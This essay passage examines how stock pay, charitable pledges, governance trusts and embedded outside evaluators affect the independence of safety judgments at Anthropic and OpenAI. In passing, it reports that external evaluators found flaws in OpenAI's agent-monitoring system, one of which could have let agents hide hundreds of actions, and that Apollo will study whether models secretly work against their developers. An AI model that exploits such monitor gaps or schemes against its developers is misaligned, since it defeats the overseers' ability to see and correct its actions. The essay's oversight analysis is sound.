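Companies that won't pay in cash could change the terms of the stock. The table shows how much an objection would cost the person making it, on average, under several arrangements. It assumes the same holdings as the invented researcher from earlier, $10 million in total with $4 million unvested. The share price falls 10 per cent if the objection succeeds, and objecting carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the job. The table compares a researcher with little influence, who has a 5 per cent chance of success, with a person who decides alone. The figures leave out salary.

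| Arrangement | Researcher with little influence | Person who decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on present terms | $450,000 | $1.4m |
| Sells each share as it vests | $420,000 | $800,000 |
| Keeps unvested stock if she leaves over safety | $50,000 | $1m |
| Index fund of equal value, still vesting | $401,000 | $420,000 |
| Cash, paid as she earns it | $0 | $0 |

Selling stock early helps decision-makers much more than ordinary testers, whose main worry is the stock that has not vested. It is also expensive when the price is rising. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged a sale at $25.91 a share, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the sellers, according to Protos. Anyone who sold $1 million of stock then gave up another $2.2 million by the listing. Few people would do that voluntarily to protect their judgment, so a company that wanted its safety staff to sell would have to make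 the sales automatic. An automatic schedule would also stop testers from timing a sale around an unpublished result.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling her what they are. If a tester puts only company stock into the trust, she still has a conflict at first because she knows what it holds. US rules for officials therefore treat the original holdings as a conflict until the trustee reports selling them or they become almost worthless. A trustee also can't sell shares during a lock-up, and unvested shares normally can't go into a trust. Once the trustee has sold all the stock, the trust removes the conflict, but selling the stock directly would do the same.

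Deferring pay is meant to make staff care about dangers that take years to appear. A company could hold back part of an evaluator's pay for several years and reduce it if a model she approved turned out to have a fault she should have caught. Large EU banks must already defer at least 40 per cent of bigger bonuses, usually for four years or more. But unless an evaluator keeps her deferred pay when she leaves, she would lose it if the company dismissed her, making the biggest loss in the table larger. Cole and colleagues also found that deferring a bonus weakened its effect, including when the bonus rewarded careful lending.

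A commenter on Scholl's post suggested a variant called "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely and massively improved the world. This would reward the right outcome, but the payout might take decades, and somebody would have to declare that the improvement had happened. Another commenter proposed paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, and then giving them a huge prize. Critics replied that this would exclude anyone without other income, and that unpaid evaluators usually get compensation from somewhere else, perhaps from people with their own aims.

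Letting people keep unvested stock when they resign over safety removes nearly all of the ordinary researcher's loss. But it is hard to decide who qualifies, because anyone who wants to leave early could claim a safety concern. A company could require a written objection to a particular decision, dated before the resignation, and ask someone outside management to confirm that the objection was made in good faith. Jacob Coxon, who forfeited his Anthropic stock in September 2026, might have failed such a test, because Axios reports that he said he had not seen the company compromise safety. A looser rule that let everyone keep a year's worth of vesting, whatever their reason for leaving, would have covered him without anyone having to assess his reasons. Companies would resist this rule, because unvested stock exists to keep people from leaving.

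This protection also leaves an employee who resigns with shares in the company she is criticising. The company could instead pay her in cash, at the share price on the day before she objected, so that her criticism couldn't lower her payout.

A broad index fund gives staff a stake in the whole stock market. If the company makes up 2 per cent of the index, as in the table, a 10 per cent fall in its shares lowers the fund by 0.2 per cent and costs the person who decides alone only $20,000. Pham-Kanter's finding about experts with ties to several competitors also supports using index funds. But they work only for decisions about one company. If AI businesses made up 40 per cent of the index and a worldwide pause halved their value, the fund would lose a fifth, or $2 million of the researcher's $10 million. Carlsmith already held stocks that depend on AI when he joined Anthropic, and Scholl thought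 that people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell those as well, though he conceded that this would be hard because AI now affects so much of the market.

### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much at a time, or to whom. A founder owns her shares until she transfers them, so she can change her mind if the share price rises sharply.

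Other staff can make pledges that the company matches, and about half of them do. According to the plan that Protos quotes, the company gives one non-voting share for each share donated by an employee whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024. For longer-serving staff, it gives three. In 2025 an employee wrote under Carlsmith's post that the match covered up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later one's. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring about $53 billion from the company. At that ratio of $2.30 to each dollar, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate.

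Some of these pledges are binding. The employee who described the match had legally committed to give half of their equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. A binding pledge reduces what employees can gain for themselves, but they may still want the share price to rise so that the charities receive more.

Suppose two employees both own 100,000 shares worth $83 each. One joined in 2023 and pledges half of hers, and the other joined in 2025 and pledges a quarter. The table shows what a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost.

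| | Joined in 2023 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Shares her charities get, with the match | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Her own loss | $415,000 | $622,500 |
| Her charities' loss | $1,660,000 | $415,000 |

Without a pledge, either employee would lose $830,000 and charities would lose nothing. The early employee's pledge halves her own loss, but the combined loss to her and her chosen causes is two and a half times what she would lose without it. If she values a dollar for those causes at more than 25 cents for herself, the pledge gives her a stronger reason to want the price to rise. For the later employee, the threshold is 50 cents. The match therefore increases the conflict most for the most generous people, who may be common among safety staff.

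A donor may also find her motive easier to excuse. She might be ashamed to explain away six omissions to protect her house, but if the money is going to charity, she could tell herself that a launch on Friday will pay for thousands of malaria nets. In experiments published in 2013, Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely found that people cheated more when others shared the gains, and more still as the number of beneficiaries grew. Nobody seems to have tested whether donors at AI companies judge risk differently from their colleagues.

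Donors who expect AI to threaten everyone have some protection against this reasoning. As one commenter on Carlsmith's post wrote, there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before you spend the money. This protects their judgment about the largest dangers, but hardly at all about a fault that might harm a few hundred people.

Donating shares sooner would help more than donating more of them. If a charity sells the shares the day it receives them, the donor no longer has a reason to care about their price. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many will also use donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement, and the donor will still want the balance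 to grow while the fund holds company stock. Anthropic could reduce the problem by fixing its match in dollars on the day of the pledge, though charities would then miss any rise in the share price.

The gifts may also extend the conflict of interest to their recipients. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruism and AI safety groups, some of which criticise Anthropic. These groups would then have their own reason to hope that its shares do well.

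### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is cheaper than any change in pay. Safety staff could state in their reports that they own stock in the company. But a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of the coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for being accurate. Advisers could examine the jars closely and gave each estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimate was high, and only half of their estimators learned this.

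| Adviser's pay depends on | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their figures by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but they marked the advice down by only about $2.70 more than they did without disclosure, so their guesses ended up further from those they would have made with honest advisers. The estimators also earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the scepticism they expected, and partly because they felt free to be less scrupulous once the estimators had been warned.

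Readers of a safety report are in the same position as the estimators. If a report says that the omissions are probably noise and that its authors own shares, an outsider can't tell how much to discount the conclusion. Disclosure hardly changes anything inside the company, because the manager who reads the report also owns the stock and already knows that everyone else does. But a tester, unlike the students, has a professional reputation to protect, so she may feel less entitled to exaggerate.

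Disclosure works better when people can do something about the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict turned it down more often when they had to disclose it, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none. Readers can also use a disclosure if they can consult another adviser or have enough data to check the advice themselves.

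AI companies could offer safety staff a choice between stock and cash of equal value, and state in each safety report how many of the people who signed it held stock. This would give staff a reason to choose cash that had nothing to do with the share price. If none of the people who signed a rival's report held stock, a company whose signers all did would have to explain why.

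## Giving the decision to people without a stake

Safety staff paid in cash would still work for the company and have friends on the launch team. Another remedy leaves their pay alone and gives part of the judgment to people who have neither money nor friends in the company. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams for three years, argues for this in *Principles for the AGI Race*, which he wrote after resigning. He thinks that when there are reasonable arguments that one option carries some risk of disaster, whoever makes the decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, ideally including the public and people in other countries. At a minimum, he thinks people without a conflict of interest should take part.

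Saunders thinks money is only part of the problem. He thinks people who have spent years building a system and making it safe also can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, because it is hard to keep both the work and the dangers in mind. This applies to the safety team as well as to executives, and selling their shares would not solve it.

He began to form these principles while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was in its most dangerous category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough, an internal group could only advise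 him, and nobody had settled what part outsiders would play. Many or all of the people who spoke up have since left.

People without a stake can take part in a decision in ways ranging from giving advice to holding a veto. Anthropic has given a group of outsiders power over its board. Anthropic and OpenAI have also invited evaluators to examine and report on their work.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

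Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure they do. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is meant to have five trustees, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. The trustees don't run the company, but they can elect and remove four of its seven directors.

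Anthropic separates votes from money by issuing five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff and the public | Ordinary shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
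| F | A company that the seven founders own | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

The founders' Class F share lets them choose the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, and if the founders can't agree, they follow the votes of the other shareholders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus had no such share and left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date, but Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that it would last only while at least three founders kept a minimum number of shares.

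The trustees have no stake, but some of the directors do. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board in 2025, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and lists a proposed $3 million purchase for another director, Chris Liddell. Liddell is one of only two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These sums are small next to a founder's $20 billion, but they would disqualify an American auditor from auditing the company.

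Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### How the founders could remove the trust

NPR reports that dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who expects the stock market to press Anthropic to put profit first, imagines a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model a couple of months for extra tests. The founders and employees would lose most if the delay lowered the share price, and Tallarita says they could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control.

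The rule does protect the trust from outside investors. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard for investors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven founders, a single founder who agrees with the trustees can prevent it.

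How much the shareholder vote limits the founders depends on whether their special share counts in it. If it does, the seven founders already have a majority when they vote together. If only Class A shares count, they have about 22 per cent and need nearly 28 points more from staff and investors. The employees' votes probably matter, since Tallarita describes an alliance with employees and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees".

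That makes the exact powers of Class E important, but the public description gives little detail. The prospectus cover mentions only limited matters. Before the filing, Reuters relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If thezvi is right about overruling the trust, the trust's fate is probably one of those matters, and the most important one for safety. Nothing suggests that employees could use these shares to vote on a particular launch.

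The votes are also unequal. They depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity, thezvi reports, and they expire when the founders' share does. In the last section's invented example, the early employee who pledged 50,000 shares would have about twice the votes of the later one who pledged 25,000. This weighting might favour the trust, since the biggest donors probably include many people who joined because they feared AI. But Anthropic's matching gifts also give their charities a large interest in the share price. The vote could still give a safety employee a rare chance to object without confronting her manager, if nobody can see how she voted.

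Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have examined companies that let people charged with protecting the company's mission override investors. Fortune (2026) reports that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have done this. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in what Fortune calls spectacular failure. The ice cream maker has accused its parent company of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive because he supported the brand's activism. OpenAI's arrangement broke down once, in November 2023.

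Three cases can't establish a rule, but OpenAI's shows a weakness that voting clauses can't fix. Its directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but the staff forced them to take him back. Anthropic's trustees could elect directors who delay a model, and the staff could force those directors to back down too. The trustees therefore need to persuade employees as well as control board seats. It may not help that thezvi considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

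### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, so they could watch training and question staff. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four smaller groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of Apollo's people will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI will give them selected unreleased models, training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged, and access to researchers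 who can explain this material.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

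Suppose the tester worked at OpenAI and told Apollo that her manager had dismissed the six omissions. Apollo could look up the 200 trials and publish what it found. But if the manager had overruled her in conversation and left no record, the public would learn of it only if OpenAI chose to confirm it. Although this rule seems reasonable for gossip, it seems poorly suited to finding out whether managers listen to concerns like hers.

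thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised, and some former OpenAI safety researchers find them unacceptable. Anthropic's terms are less settled. In early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and only removes confidential information.

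The companies have a legitimate fear that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the details that show why a model is dangerous may also reveal how the company built it, so when a company removes those details, it can be hard to tell whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding the danger.

Neither company appears to have given evaluators the power to stop a launch. They can warn managers privately and the public later, but a report due four months after a launch can't delay it.

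### What the first reviews found

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to try out the arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

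Two people found these faults in three weeks, which is strong evidence that outsiders can add something. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also let OpenAI remove sensitive passages and could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every fault affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked. Apollo's later terms improve on this by letting it describe the effect of any removals.

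According to the Los Angeles Times, METR has also reported that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI. METR published the finding even though it was awkward for Amodei, who was calling for a slower pace at the time.

Independence doesn't help these reviews overcome the general limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model.

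### How evaluators could lose their independence

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

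An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. AI companies could copy the whole system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators and recheck some of their work.

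Each company currently chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model even if it never took the company's money. The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

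Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they judge. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners, some of whom later joined law firms whose applications they had reviewed. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that could plausibly have hired them. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring, and the extra patents seem to have been of lower quality. These findings don't establish motive, since an examiner may simply have liked a firm's work. But AI evaluators have more to gain than patent examiners, since a job at one of these companies can come with millions of dollars in stock. A rule against joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would reduce the temptation, though it would also make evaluation a less attractive career.

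Long contact is a separate danger, because evaluators who share an office with the launch team may absorb its outlook, as bank regulators absorbed that of the banks. Accountants have argued for decades about rotating auditors to limit such contact. The EU generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, while the United States requires only a change of lead partner every five. The evidence on rotation is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an audit relationship and found no sign that it grew more likely in long ones. One explanation is that new auditors know too little about the client, but companies planning fraud may also switch auditors.

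When evaluators visit an AI company for four months, inexperience is a bigger risk than capture. Replacing individual evaluators every year or two seems better than replacing their whole organisation, because colleagues can pass on what they have learned. The American rule for auditors similarly replaces partners but lets the firm stay.

Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the firings,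 employees who have heard that account will probably tell evaluators less.

### Safety organisations with company stock

Non-profit evaluators don't take fees from the company, but they depend on donors, and much of what Anthropic's staff have pledged to donate will probably go to safety organisations, as stock or cash. An evaluator that refused any payment from Anthropic could still have a budget that depends on Anthropic's share price.

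Safety organisations seem to have no common rule on accepting money from AI companies and their employees. METR's stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. That policy doesn't settle whether to accept gifts from the companies' employees. Many charities sell donated shares as soon as they arrive, which is the obvious precaution. If a safety group kept $5 million of donated shares, a 10 per cent fall in the price would cost it $500,000, enough to pay for a few researchers, whereas selling at once would avoid that loss.

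Selling the shares doesn't remove the group's interest in next year's gift, which will depend on the share price and on whether the donors still like the group. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by limiting how much of its budget comes from employees of any one company and publishing the figure. It could also refuse such gifts while it is evaluating the company, but it may not find enough other donors.

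A founder can keep influence through shares he has given away. Amodei votes 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, that belong to donor-advised funds. The company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, whose shares normally carry no votes. If that fund supports evaluators, the same questions will arise on a larger scale.

### What outsiders don't know

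Outsiders have less to lose from a delay, but they usually know less about the model. An outside evaluator embedded at the company might not know which of 200 trials to read first.

Suppose 100 models each have one serious fault. Insiders notice 80 of the faults but, with a launch approaching, raise only 40. Evaluators without a stake know less and notice only 50, but they report every one. If the two groups find faults independently, together they report 70. If insiders also shared every doubt with the evaluators, who reported them all, the total would rise to 90. Insiders had already noticed 20 of the 30 faults that went unreported in the first case.

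Companies could automatically send outside evaluators the complete results of every safety test, including those that staff consider noise. A tester would not have to decide whether six omissions were serious enough to report, and sending them would not mean accusing her friends. The evaluator would ask her whether the test had any known bugs and run more trials. If the company had also agreed to wait for the evaluator's answer on unclear results, those trials could finish before the launch.
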